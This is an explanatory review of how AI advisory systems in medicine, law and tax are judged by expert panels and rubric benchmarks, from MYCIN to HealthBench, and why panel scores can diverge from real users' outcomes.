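# Expert panel ratings of AI advisers and their results with the public in medicine, law and tax

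## From an approved answer to a good outcome

An advisory system is software that answers a person's question or recommends what to do, and leaves the decision to that person. Examples include online symptom checkers, the help assistants in tax-filing programs, and general chatbots such as ChatGPT when someone asks them about a rash or an eviction notice. Before such a system goes into use, its developers or outside researchers often run an expert panel evaluation, in which doctors, lawyers or tax professionals judge its answers to a set of cases, usually without any real users taking part. Field performance is how well people fare when they use the system for their own problems, measured by their decisions or by what follows from them. A system can score well on either measure and badly on the other.

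### Who asks for advice

Most people who ask AI for advice are lay users, meaning they have no professional training in the field. Health is the best-documented case. KFF (2026), a US health policy research organisation, found in a June poll that 29% of American adults use AI tools for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier. According to KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), most of those who turn to chatbots want a quick answer, but one in five named the cost of care or trouble getting it as a major reason. For some of them, the realistic alternative to a chatbot is getting no professional advice.

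In the winter of 2025–26, the law reform charity JUSTICE and the Administrative Fairness Lab ran a British survey of 3,287 people. JUSTICE reports in *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* that 1,428 of them had had a legal dispute in the previous two years, and 233 of those (16.3%) had taken it to a chatbot. These were everyday problems such as faulty goods, withheld deposits and dismissals. People asked about their rights, and also for draft letters and plain-English versions of what their own lawyers had written.

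Use of AI for tax is smaller but growing. In a survey by the software company Qlik, 11% of Americans who had to file a return in 2026 had used AI for help with it or planned to, compared with 23% of those aged 18 to 24, according to MyChesCo's *Survey Finds AI Use in Taxes Rising but Privacy Concerns Persist*. ChatGPT received four times as many tax queries in the first quarter of 2026 as a year before, according to OpenAI's own figures, reported by Government Technology. *Is AI Generated Tax Advice Making the Grade?* (2024), a notice from the Taxpayer Advocate Service, which represents taxpayers inside the US tax authority, warns that chatbots may get complex questions wrong.

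### What a panel judges

Almost all panels rate accuracy, and they often rate several other qualities too. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework from Google that groups these qualities under accuracy, safety and usefulness. Accuracy covers agreement with medical consensus and the absence of invented claims. Safety covers how severe and how likely any harm would be, and whether the answer makes a dangerous omission, such as leaving out a warning symptom. Usefulness covers completeness, plain language, tone and whether the reader could take a next step. An answer may be accurate but unsafe, or accurate and safe but too complicated to use.

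In *Personalizing prostate cancer education for patients using an EHR-Integrated LLM agent*, three clinicians each scored a chatbot's conversations from one to three on each of six dimensions, including correctness, completeness and "patient-readiness", and the researchers averaged the three scores. Such an average can hide a lot of disagreement. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues write that two physicians commonly diverge by 30–40% or more on a rating task.

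The cases are often vignettes, which are short descriptions of an imagined person's problem written for the test. To mark answers right or wrong, scorers need a reference standard, the answer treated as correct. McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026) explain in *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* that this may be a diagnosis from a patient's chart or the consensus of an expert panel. When a free-text answer has no single correct version, raters use a list of criteria. In medicine, scorers often mark the disposition, which is the course of action chosen for a problem, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Some tests add a simulated user, a language model told to play a person seeking advice. This makes the test more like a conversation, though McKinney and colleagues note that simulated users typically need to be validated too.

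### The chain from question to outcome

In an invented case, a 45-year-old woman has one swollen, sore calf three days after a nine-hour flight home. The right course is a medical assessment the same day, because the cause may be a blood clot.

She first has to describe the problem. She may write that her calf hurts after a run and leave out the flight because she doesn't know it matters. The system then has to answer, and some systems decline many questions. The answer rate is the share of questions within a system's scope that it answers. Any answer it gives has to be right. The next step is uptake, which means that she recognises the good advice in the answer and acts on it. If the clot is fourth in a list of six possible causes, with a strained muscle at the top, she may well rest the leg and wait. The last step is the result, which neither she nor the software fully controls, because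 the clot may dissolve untreated or the clinic may miss it.

A panel judging a vignette of the same case is given the flight, the swelling and her age. The panellists rate the answer, but they don't see which of those facts a patient would report or what she would do with the advice. Most of the published evidence has the same limits. Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026) identified 4,609 peer-reviewed studies of language models in clinical medicine and found that 3,561 used simulated scenarios or exam-style tasks. Only 1,048 used data from real patients, and 19 of those were prospective randomised trials.

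Probabilities make the consequence plain. Write F for "the user supplies enough facts", R for "the answer is right" and A for "the user acts on it". The chance that all three happen is

P(F and R and A) = P(F) × P(R | F) × P(A | F and R)

where the vertical bar means "given that". Each factor after the first applies only to the people who got through the steps before it. That condition matters, because someone who describes a problem well may also be better at using the answer, and overall averages for each step would then give the wrong product.

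In a hypothetical example, a panel gives the system complete vignettes and finds 95% of its answers right. When the public uses the system, 80% of people supply enough facts. The system answers 90% of those people correctly, slightly less than the panel's figure because they give the facts out of order and mixed with irrelevant ones. Of the people who get a right answer, 60% act on it.

0.80 × 0.90 × 0.60 = 0.432

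Of 1,000 users, 800 give enough facts, 720 of them get a right answer, and 432 act on it. The approval rate is 95% but the success rate is only about 43%, even though no single step looks disastrous. A developer who watches only the panel score will work on improving the answers, where there is the least left to gain. Making the answers perfect for everyone who supplied enough facts would raise success only to 48%, while raising uptake from 60% to 80% without changing the answers would raise it to nearly 58%.

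The example assumes that the system always answers and that a good decision counts as success. If the system declines a third of questions, the calculation needs another factor, about 0.67, for the share it answers. Counting results instead of decisions requires a further factor for the chance that a good decision turns out well.

Public health researchers have long reasoned this way. Tugwell, Robinson and colleagues (2006), in *Systematic reviews and knowledge translation*, define a treatment's "community effectiveness" as its efficacy multiplied by access, diagnostic accuracy, provider compliance and patient adherence. In their hypothetical example, a vaccination programme with 85% efficacy is 51% effective among a country's richest people and 33% effective among its poorest, although both groups receive the same vaccine. Scott and Glasziou (2012), in *Improving effectiveness of clinical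 medicine*, describe a "leaky pipe" of seven steps between published research and a patient who keeps to a treatment, and use it to help explain why people routinely follow no more than a third of guideline recommendations. Such losses are therefore not unique to AI, and only measurement can show their size for a given advisory system.

### Four sources of a gap

A system's panel score may differ from its field result because of how the test cases were selected. Spectrum bias is the error in measured accuracy that occurs when test cases are easier, harder or more clear-cut than those in practice. McKinney and colleagues point out that real medicine includes equivocal presentations as well as textbook ones, and they suggest using consecutive real cases to capture the mixture. The bias can make a score too high if the test set is full of textbook cases, or too low if specialists have filled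 it with rare, tricky ones.

Members of the public also word their questions differently from the people who write tests. In *A cross-sectional evaluation of large language model chatbot interfaces*, which compared five chatbots on questions about shingles, researchers and dermatologists chose the questions and no patients took part. *A comparative evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented advice* put 60 standardised questions about diabetic nerve pain to five systems, one message each, and acknowledges that real consultations involve incomplete histories, follow-up questions and emotion. Distribution shift is any difference between the questions a system was tested on and those it receives in use. It includes differences of topic as well as phrasing, so it overlaps with the selection of cases. Phrasing and case selection still need separate remedies, because a tester can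 draw a representative sample of problems and then make the test unrepresentative by rewriting each one in a clinician's prose.

Poor uptake occurs later, after the system has given good advice. The user may misread the advice, distrust it, fail to tell it apart from bad suggestions, or be unable to afford to follow it. A test that ends with the answer cannot detect this loss, however well its cases are chosen and worded.

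An expert's rating is a surrogate measure, something easy to measure that stands in for the outcome that matters. A doctor who scores an answer as clear and actionable is guessing what a layperson will do with it. That guess may be too generous, or it may be too harsh, since a rater can take marks off for a missing caveat that would not have changed what any user did.

### A gap and a lack of benefit

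Evidence that a system's field results fall below its panel score is not evidence that users would have done at least as well without the system, but discussions of these systems often treat the two claims as one.

In the invented example, the 43% covers only people who succeeded by following the system's advice. Others get a poor answer, or ignore a good one, and still do something sensible because they have a sister who is a nurse or are cautious by nature. If that holds for a quarter of the remaining 568 people, another 142 succeed and the total comes to about 57%. This is far below 95%, so there is a gap. Whether the system helps depends on how many people would have chosen well without it, which the chain doesn't include. If that figure is 45%, the system helps a good deal despite the gap, but if it is 60%, the system does slight harm. A system with no gap can also be useless, if the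 panel score, field result and unaided result are all 60%.

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues report a randomised trial in which chatbots working alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%. A control group using its ordinary sources did better than the chatbot users.

Comparing chatbot users with everyone else is not a fair way to measure benefit, because the two groups differ in other ways. In the JUSTICE survey, chatbot users were younger than other respondents and more likely to have a job. They used 3.7 sources of help on average, against 1.9 for others, though a smaller share had consulted a solicitor (33.9% against 44.6%). Only 6% of chatbot users relied on the chatbot alone. Any of these differences could make their disputes end better or worse than other people's.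 Random assignment removes this problem. The comparison group should then have whatever help people would otherwise use, since few would use none.

### What counts as a good outcome

A medical study can measure only the decision, by checking whether the disposition matched the reference standard, or it can follow the patient and record recovery, complications and needless visits. These later events matter more, but they are harder to trace to the advice because they have many other causes. McKinney and colleagues describe this trade-off for clinical trials, giving mortality as an example of a meaningful endpoint that is hard to attribute. Still, illness tends to become apparent within days or weeks, and clinics and hospitals keep records of people who seek care.

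A good outcome in law is harder to define. For a tenant, it might be getting a deposit back without too much expense, delay or worry. But the result also depends on the landlord, the evidence and whoever decides the dispute, so a tenant can lose despite sound advice or win despite bad advice. Many disputes are settled privately or lapse. Someone who drops a claim after correctly learning that it is hopeless has had a good outcome, but it won't appear in any court file. JUSTICE's open questions include whether people act on what chatbots tell them and how their disputes then end. It plans to start investigating these with follow-up interviews.

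A good outcome in tax is fairly easy to define but hard to observe. The person files on time and claims everything they are entitled to and nothing else. A filer may be pleased with a large refund that is the result of an error. Tax authorities examine only a small share of returns closely, sometimes years after filing, so most people who made an undetected error on a chatbot's advice will assume their return was correct. Those who overpaid because the chatbot never mentioned a credit have even less reason to discover the mistake.

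## Evaluations by expert panels

Outcomes are hard to trace, so developers have relied on expert opinion since the first advisory systems appeared, and the basic procedure has changed little in fifty years. A panel's ratings depend heavily on whether the judges know which answers came from a machine and whether they also rate human professionals.

### MYCIN

In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford University developed MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on antibiotics for serious infections. The doctor answered a series of questions about the patient, and the program used hand-written if-then rules to recommend drugs, often before the laboratory had identified the organism causing the infection.

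MYCIN's developers counted its advice as correct when it agreed with the experts, even if both turned out to be wrong. In *The Problem of Evaluation*, a chapter of their 1984 book on the program, they explain why they didn't judge it by the organism that the laboratory eventually found or by whether the patient recovered. Sensible treatment may cover the four most likely bacteria and miss a rare fifth that no expert would have expected. Patients can also die despite getting the right drug, or recover despite getting the wrong one.

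In the first evaluation, five infectious disease doctors at Stanford reviewed 15 cases. Each ran one case through the program, then read printouts of its questions and advice for the other 14. Their approval rate was just under 75%, though they complained that they couldn't get a feel for a patient from a typescript. The second evaluation used ten judges, five of them from outside Stanford, who read copies of 15 patients' charts up to the treatment decision. The team had refined the program's rules in the meantime, but approval was again about 75%.

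In both studies the judges knew they were rating a computer, and the developers suspected that they applied a stricter standard than they would to a human consultant. One judge doubted that the computer had "an adequate sense of how sick this patient is". The developers had hoped that a majority of experts would approve the advice in at least 90% of cases before anyone used the program on patients. They didn't know whether a human specialist could reach that figure.

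Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, dealt with both problems by hiding the program's prescriptions among those written by people. They prepared summaries of ten difficult meningitis cases, which a doctor unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods had picked from hospital records. Each summary gave the history, examination, laboratory results and hospital course up to treatment. MYCIN, five Stanford faculty specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed from the same summaries. The human prescribers could consult textbooks and had no time limit. The treatments the patients had actually received formed a tenth set of prescriptions.

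Eight specialists from other institutions then judged all 100 prescriptions, which the researchers had put into a standard format and random order. Nobody told the judges that one prescriber was a program. For each case, each judge wrote down their own choice of treatment, then marked each prescription as equivalent to that choice, an acceptable alternative or not acceptable. The first two marks counted as approval.

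| Prescriber | Approvals (of 80 ratings) | Cases approved by most judges (of 10) | Cases where the drugs missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Treating doctors | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
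| Faculty 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

The five faculty specialists averaged 55.5%. MYCIN's lead over the best of them was two ratings out of 80, and with only ten cases the study can't show that the program was better than a specialist. It does show that the program was in the specialists' range, and that this range was much lower than the developers had assumed. MYCIN's score of 65% looks like a failure against a target of 90%, and only the inclusion of human prescribers made it clear that the score was above the specialists' average.

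### Why MYCIN went unused

MYCIN was intended for doctors, so none of the three evaluations concerned lay users. Stanford never put it into routine use. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, another chapter of the same book, says that the developers held back from a clinical trial because they expected doctors to reject the program. Most doctors were content with the way they already chose antibiotics. To consult MYCIN, a doctor had to find a free terminal, log on and type answers to a long list of questions, many of which asked for laboratory results that another Stanford computer already held. When the machine was busy, a consultation could take 30 minutes to an hour.

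Two of the project's medical experts were also leaving Stanford, money to extend the rules was hard to find, and the team had become more interested in new designs. Active work stopped in late 1978, and within five years new antibiotics had made the program's knowledge badly out of date.

The answers were good, but uptake was zero. The team designed its next program, ONCOCIN, around the routine of Stanford's cancer clinic. It replaced a form that doctors had been filling in by hand, took five to seven minutes at the terminal, and went into limited use in May 1981.

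### Tax planning and law

In the early 1980s Robert Michaelsen used a general-purpose framework derived from MYCIN to build TAXADVISOR, a prototype that recommended estate-planning measures. One of its rules recommends a short-term trust for a client who wants to shift income from property to someone else for at least ten years. O'Leary reports in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Accounting* that the system produced results similar to those of human experts.

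The evidence behind that statement is thin. In *Validation of Expert Systems*, a 1987 review of tests of accounting programs, O'Leary reports that Michaelsen's 1982 evaluation compared the system with two outside experts on two cases that the participants chose. Two cases can show that a program works at all, but they can't support an approval rate. O'Leary also found that evaluations in this field generally didn't hide from the judges which answers came from the computer.

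Michaelsen's second system used rules drawn from interviews with tax experts to match a client with a suitable type of tax shelter in property or in oil and gas. According to the abstract in JATA's Fall 1987 issue, tax specialists evaluated this system blind, unlike his first, and Michaelsen concluded that such systems were feasible. That claim is much weaker than the one MYCIN's developers could make, because showing feasibility doesn't require comparing the system's success rate with that of human advisers.

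These programs, too, were mostly aids for professionals. Karlinsky and O'Leary (1990), in *Tax-Based Expert Systems*, write that research had concentrated on prototypes and that most expert systems were advisory, with a human expert reviewing the recommendation and its logic before anyone acted. They also point out that tax knowledge expires quickly. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 created a new minimum tax for companies and forced major changes to ExperTAX, a program used by the accounting firm Coopers & Lybrand. A panel's approval of tax advice therefore applies to a particular version of both the law and the software.

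According to O'Leary's review, accounting decisions are hard to judge because they often have no single right solution, experts may belong to different schools of thought, and a good decision may still have a bad result. The same is true of legal advice. If a landlord keeps a tenant's deposit to pay for repainting after a four-year tenancy, one lawyer might advise a formal letter, another an immediate claim, and a third a quick settlement for half the money. Each could be defensible, depending on the evidence and how much trouble the tenant will put up with. Lawyers who mark an answer against their own preferred course will reject sound advice, so a legal panel needs something like MYCIN's category of acceptable alternatives. It also needs judges who know the law where the tenant lives, because the right answer may differ between jurisdictions.

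### Chatbots against doctors on a public forum

Language models made panel studies far easier to run because researchers could ask a system any question in ordinary English. The best-known early example is *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, by Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023). They randomly selected 195 exchanges from a Reddit forum where verified doctors volunteer answers to medical questions. In December 2022 they pasted each original question into ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5 at the time.

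Three health professionals judged each pair of answers. They saw the full question and both answers in random order, with revealing phrases such as "I'm an artificial intelligence" removed. They preferred the chatbot's answer in 78.6% of the 585 evaluations. They rated 78.5% of the chatbot's answers good or very good in quality, compared with 22.1% of the doctors' answers. For empathy, they rated 45.1% of the chatbot's answers empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the doctors'.

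Unlike most panels, this one used real questions in the public's own words. But the people who had asked them took no part, and the AI's answers were compared with brief replies from unpaid volunteers. The raters' initials match those of five of the paper's co-authors, so the panel was not independent of the research team. It also had no reference standard. The researchers averaged the raters' opinions, a method they describe as suited to subjective judgements such as scoring figure skating. The quality ratings show how much health professionals liked the information, and nobody separately checked whether it was correct.

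Later studies have mostly had similar results. *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* had assessors rate replies to health questions from Reddit in ten areas. More than 90% of the ratings were favourable in nine areas for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and in seven for GPT-5. For replies tagged as coming from physicians, at least 45% of the ratings were unfavourable in nine areas. In *Patient Education in Bariatric Surgery*, chatbots scored higher than a group of experts for accuracy and completeness, on questions the researchers had chosen because chatbots could realistically be expected to answer them correctly.

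*Human vs. artificial intelligence* is one exception. It compared answers to real questions about drug treatment, and the physicians outperformed ChatGPT. The study also showed that blinding can fail in this kind of design. Its three evaluators, who ranged from a beginner to an expert, recognised the chatbot's answers as AI-written in 98.6% to 100% of cases. Removing the giveaway phrases was presumably enough to disguise MYCIN's prescriptions, which were lists of drugs, but a chatbot's prose has a recognisable style. Researchers can't know whether blinding worked unless they ask their judges to guess the source, as these researchers did.

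### From judges to rubrics

Specialists have little time, which limits how much a panel can rate. Judges in MYCIN's second evaluation received a small fee, but some still took more than a year to return their forms. Yu and colleagues used only ten cases, largely because each judge had 100 prescriptions to rate. Recent benchmarks avoid this limit by having physicians write the marking scheme and a language model apply it.

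The main example is HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which presents a similar Chinese benchmark, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. GPT-4.1 then checks whether an answer meets each criterion. The designers compared the model's grading with physicians' grading, but physicians don't need to read each new system's answers.

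For the woman with the swollen calf in the earlier invented example, a rubric might give 10 points for urging a medical assessment the same day, 5 for naming a blood clot as a possible cause, 3 for asking about breathlessness and 2 for plain language. It might subtract 6 for recommending massage. An answer that omits the question about breathlessness but gets everything else right earns 17 of 20 points, or 85%. The score is the same whether the advice to see a doctor that day is in the first line or the ninth paragraph, unless the rubric includes a criterion for where the advice appears.

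HealthBench's item weights are a weak point. *GAPS* (2025), which proposes a rival benchmark, objects that physicians wrote and weighted each item by hand without explaining why some mattered more than others or tying the items to published medical evidence. *GAPS* generates its criteria automatically from clinical guidelines, so readers can see where each criterion comes from, but they can't determine from a guideline how much a patient needs to hear.

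*ClinConsensus* changes the scoring instead. Each of its 2,500 cases has exactly 30 criteria, and an answer that falls below a threshold set with physicians' help gets no credit. This prevents a system from earning a respectable average with answers that each cover a small part of what is needed. About 60% of the cases are addressed to professionals. HealthBench Professional, a successor to the original benchmark, is entirely for professionals. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes it as 525 cases in which a clinician consults the model, each with its own physician-written rubric. A high score on this test is evidence of how well a model helps doctors, but any conclusion about lay users would need further support.

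How well a rubric reproduces expert judgement depends on how it is written. *RubricsTree* (2026) compared two automated graders of personal health assistants with a panel of six experts. It measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. A grader that works from general principles, a type already used in industry, reached 0.431. The new grader, which breaks the judgement into many specific criteria, reached 0.787. Agreement was weakest on explanations, at 0.657, and perfect on the handling of health data. The quality of an explanation is harder to reduce to a checklist, and it may matter most to lay readers.

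### How far experts agree

Any score that rests on expert opinion has a ceiling set by how often experts agree with each other. In the 1979 MYCIN study, two judges chosen at random agreed on whether a prescription was acceptable only 59.1% of the time. That is worse than it sounds. The judges approved 428 of the 800 prescriptions they rated, or 53.5%, and two people who approved at that rate by tossing a weighted coin would agree about half the time:

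0.535² + 0.465² ≈ 0.50

The panel consisted of eight published authorities on the disease. Their observed agreement was 0.591, and 0.502 was expected by chance. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, here roughly (0.591 − 0.502) / (1 − 0.502), or 0.18.

The developers looked for an explanation of the disagreement that would let them correct the scores, but found none. The disagreement was not concentrated in a few cases or prescribers. Some judges were more lenient than others, but that didn't predict which pairs would disagree, and there was only slight evidence of rival schools of thought. In 37 of the 800 ratings, judges contradicted themselves by rejecting a treatment identical to their own or by marking the same treatment differently for two prescribers. Some judges had apparently considered doses, which they had been instructed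 to ignore.

The judges' own treatment choices give a rough estimate of the highest approval rating anyone could achieve. Where a judge's choice matched one of the ten prescriptions, the other judges had in effect already rated it. On that basis, the judges' own treatments won 69.9% approval. This figure may be too high, because judges could look through the ten prescriptions before choosing a treatment. If the country's leading specialists could satisfy one another only about 70% of the time, MYCIN's 65% was close to the maximum, and no one could have met the original target of 90%.

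Half a century later, physicians still disagree about individual answers. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) attributes 81.8% of the variation to the individual case, a residual that the study's other factors do not explain. Missing context more than doubled the odds of disagreement, and lay users often leave context out. A panel that agrees well on complete vignettes may therefore agree much less on the questions a system receives in use, which would make the reference standard for those questions less certain.

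O'Leary noted in 1987 that a standard based on agreement also ignores the possibility that the system's solution is better than the expert's. A judge may mark an unfamiliar but superior answer wrong. This problem was minor when programs imitated specialists but has become more important as AI systems overtake them on some tasks.

### Length, tone and missing context

In the study by Ayers and colleagues, the chatbot's answers averaged 211 words and the physicians' averaged 52. Longer answers have room for more causes, warnings and sympathy, so a preference for them may reflect better content, greater length or both. The researchers also compared the chatbot's answers with only the longer physician replies, but this can't fully separate content from length, because the longest quarter of the physicians' replies started at 62 words, while three-quarters of the chatbot's ran to at least 168.

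Longer answers don't always get higher ratings. In the study of drug questions, the physicians' answers were rated higher than ChatGPT's, although their median length was 77 words against ChatGPT's 186. But long answers can sway automated graders too, so HealthBench Professional adjusts its scores for length.

One exchange from Ayers and colleagues shows how tone can affect ratings. Someone had hit their head on a metal bar and asked whether to see a doctor. The volunteer doctor replied with a short list of danger signs and an instruction to rush to the emergency room if any appeared within 24 hours. The raters scored this reply slightly higher than the chatbot's for quality of information (4.67 against 4.33 out of 5) but much lower for empathy (2.33 against 4.67), and all three preferred the chatbot's answer overall. A worried person might well share that preference. But the doctor's shorter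 list could make the danger signs easier for someone with a head injury to remember, though only a test with readers could settle that.

Experts rating an answer's clarity also fill gaps in it without noticing, because they already understand the subject. Another doctor on the forum told a person with rectal bleeding and a painful swelling that it "could be an infected pilonidal cyst" and recommended primary or urgent care. A health professional reading this knows what such a cyst is, roughly how urgent it is and what a clinic will do about it, but the person who asked may not know any of this. Similarly, a doctor can quickly sort a chatbot's list of possible causes by likelihood, while a lay user may read them as equally likely.

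### When panels are too harsh

Most of these influences would make a panel score higher than field performance, but some would make it lower. MYCIN's developers suspected that judges are stricter with a machine, which is plausible but hard to confirm from their own data. A majority of judges approved the advice in about 75% of cases when they knew its source, and in 70% when they didn't. Prejudice against computers should have made approval lower when judges knew the source. But the two figures come from different infections and different cases, and the ten meningitis cases were deliberately difficult, so the comparison can neither confirm nor rule out such a prejudice.

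Better evidence comes from an experiment that varied the label. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* repeated the comparison by Ayers and colleagues with a large sample of online participants, who also rated the chatbot's answers higher. But they gave higher empathy ratings to answers they believed a physician had written, regardless of who wrote them. Chatbot answers carrying a physician's name received the highest ratings. This shows that a label alone can change a score, but it doesn't prove that specialists mark down a computer's choice of drug, because the raters were members of the public and were judging empathy.

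The 1979 study offers stronger evidence that judges can be harsh for reasons unrelated to labels. MYCIN's recommended drugs would have been effective against the organism in all ten patients, yet the judges rejected its advice in 28 of 80 ratings. For a patient with meningococcal meningitis, MYCIN prescribed penicillin, the same drug that four of the eight judges had chosen. The other four wanted a second drug alongside it until the laboratory had identified the organism, and they marked penicillin alone as unacceptable.

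Yu and colleagues warn against judging a prescription only by whether it covers the organism, since a good prescription must also guard against other likely infections and avoid needless drugs. This is reasonable, because the doctors had to choose before they knew the organism. Even so, ranking people by panel approval gives a different order from ranking them by coverage. The faculty member with the lowest approval rate, 42.5%, covered every treatable organism, while the one with the highest, 62.5%, missed one. A panel's rejection of a third of a system's advice therefore doesn't show that a third of the system's users would be harmed.

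### What a panel can establish

A panel can show whether a system has professional knowledge. The MYCIN judges did not know who had written each prescription, yet their ratings put the student last, the resident near the bottom and most of the faculty above them. Although the judges disagreed with one another, their ratings reflected expertise. A system that such a panel rates poorly on complete, well-described cases is unlikely to do better when a lay user gives it a partial account of the same problem.

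Panels can also catch gross errors if these are common enough to appear in the sample. In the MYCIN study, seven prescriptions failed to cover a treatable organism, and five of those involved a single patient with tuberculous meningitis. The chance of seeing at least one error in n independent answers is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the share of answers that contain one. If a system gives dangerous advice once in every 100 answers, a panel with ten cases has about a 10% chance of seeing an example, and a panel with 195 cases has an 86% chance. At one in 1,000, the larger panel's chance drops to 18%. Benchmarks with thousands of conversations are much more likely to find rare errors, as long as someone has written a criterion that the error would violate and the automated grader detects the violation.

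The comparison with professionals is often the most useful result, but it is fair only when both sides have the same information. Yu and colleagues gave MYCIN and the Stanford doctors identical summaries, and Ayers and colleagues gave the chatbot the same text that the forum's doctors had read. This condition is artificial, because a doctor in a clinic can also press on the abdomen, notice that the patient is short of breath and ask when the pain began. When a panel finds that a chatbot matches doctors on written cases, it is judging doctors who could not examine or question the patient.

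## How test cases are chosen

A panel can rate every answer fairly and still produce a misleading score, because the score also depends on which cases the panel receives. Suppose a system is right on 95% of routine questions and 60% of difficult ones. If r is the share of routine questions in a set, the system's accuracy on the whole set is

0.95r + 0.60(1 − r)

A system that answers 95% of routine questions and 60% of difficult ones correctly scores 88% on a test set that is 80% routine. If the public asks routine and difficult questions in equal numbers, the system gets only 77.5% of them right. If specialists instead choose mostly difficult cases, so that only 20% of the test is routine, the system scores 67%, which is 10.5 points below its accuracy with the same public.

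The mix of routine and difficult questions in a test can decide which of two systems scores higher. For example, one system might be right on 95% of routine questions and 60% of difficult ones, and another on 85% and 80%. The first scores 88% on a test where 80% of the questions are routine, and the second scores 84%. But the second would serve the public better if half of the public's questions were difficult, because it would answer 82.5% of them correctly, compared with 77.5% for the first.

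Anyone who knows the score for each kind of question, and how often the public asks each kind, can correct for the test's mix of questions by weighting the scores by those frequencies. This doesn't help with kinds of question the test left out, and it assumes that the test's routine questions are as easy as the routine questions people ask.

### Spectrum bias

Medical researchers described this problem in 1978, when Ransohoff and Feinstein warned in the New England Journal of Medicine that a diagnostic test may look better than it is unless researchers try it on a broad enough range of people with and without the disease. One of their examples was a blood test for carcinoembryonic antigen, a protein associated with bowel cancer, which had raised hopes that later faded. Patients with advanced cancer are easy to tell from healthy volunteers, but doctors in a clinic need to tell a small early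 tumour from an inflamed bowel.

Later writers called this error spectrum bias. *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, a teaching text, links it to studies that recruit sick and healthy people separately, which tend to get unusually clear-cut examples of both. The same thing happens when someone tests an advisory system with a few made-up cases that are either obvious emergencies or obviously minor problems. In tax, a tool that states the general rule and omits the exceptions will do very well on a test made of ordinary cases.

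Ransohoff and Feinstein also warned that researchers should establish the true diagnosis without knowing the test result. Similarly, panellists rating advice should settle the reference standard before reading the system's answer, since a fluent answer may influence what they consider correct.

### Composed cases with one right answer

Many studies of symptom checkers use the same 45 vignettes, which The BMJ published in 2015. Clinicians developed them from textbooks and other medical sources. Fifteen are emergencies, 15 need a doctor less urgently and 15 need only self-care. Kopka, Napierala and colleagues object in *The RepVig framework for designing use-case specific representative vignettes* (2024) that clinicians may describe symptoms differently from patients and often include examination findings that a person at home wouldn't have.

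Some researchers filter the set further. *Importance of Patient History in Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Medical Diagnosis* excluded 3 of the 45 vignettes because they had no distinct diagnosis and 12 because they contained no physical examination or laboratory tests. These exclusions suited a study of how doctors' information contributes to a diagnosis, but they removed a third of the cases, including those most like a lay user's situation, since lay users rarely have laboratory results.

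Requiring one right answer also affects the form of the question. Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026) write in *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* that multiple-choice exams can overestimate clinical ability because models can guess or exploit patterns in the options. *TaxPraBen* (2026), a Chinese tax benchmark, criticises an earlier benchmark for testing arithmetic and text interpretation separately. Some models ranked well on the separate tasks but struggled with realistic problems that needed both.

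The official answer may also be incomplete, which can make a score too low. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) tested legal search tools on questions about unemployment law in all 50 US states. The official answers came from the US Department of Labor, and the researchers found that they omitted a meaningful number of valid provisions. A tool that found one of these provisions would have lost marks.

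### Complete facts

*When to Stop Asking* (2026) points out that medical benchmarks have largely assumed that the system has all the information it needs. In *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, Lou and Shin (2026) similarly argue that every legal benchmark they know of supplies facts that a lawyer has already selected and put in order, so the scores are an upper bound on how well the systems would serve people without a lawyer. The upper-bound claim goes a little too far, because law exam questions may be harder than those most tenants or employees ask.

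A test can be hard even when it supplies all the facts. *TaxCalcBench* (2025), from the tax software company Column Tax, gave models everything they needed to calculate 51 fairly simple US tax returns. The best models of mid-2025 got fewer than a third right. Newer models may do much better, but the test doesn't measure whether filers know which facts to provide.

Studies that remove facts from test cases find that models become less accurate. *MedClarify* (2026) hid one type of information at a time, such as symptoms, medical history or laboratory tests, from standard cases, and the models' diagnoses became less accurate. *ClinDet-Bench* (2026) had models apply clinical scoring systems to patients with some values missing. In 81.6% of the errors it analysed, the model had assumed a plausible value for a missing item and reached a firm conclusion.

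A firm conclusion is sometimes justified even when a fact is missing, because no possible value of that fact would change it. *ClinDet-Bench* tests whether models recognize such cases, but *When to Stop Asking* identifies a flaw in its design. The benchmark's researchers made the incomplete cases by progressively deleting facts from complete ones, so the cases with the fewest facts were also the least likely to have a definite answer. A model could do well by counting the facts without working out whether the missing ones mattered.

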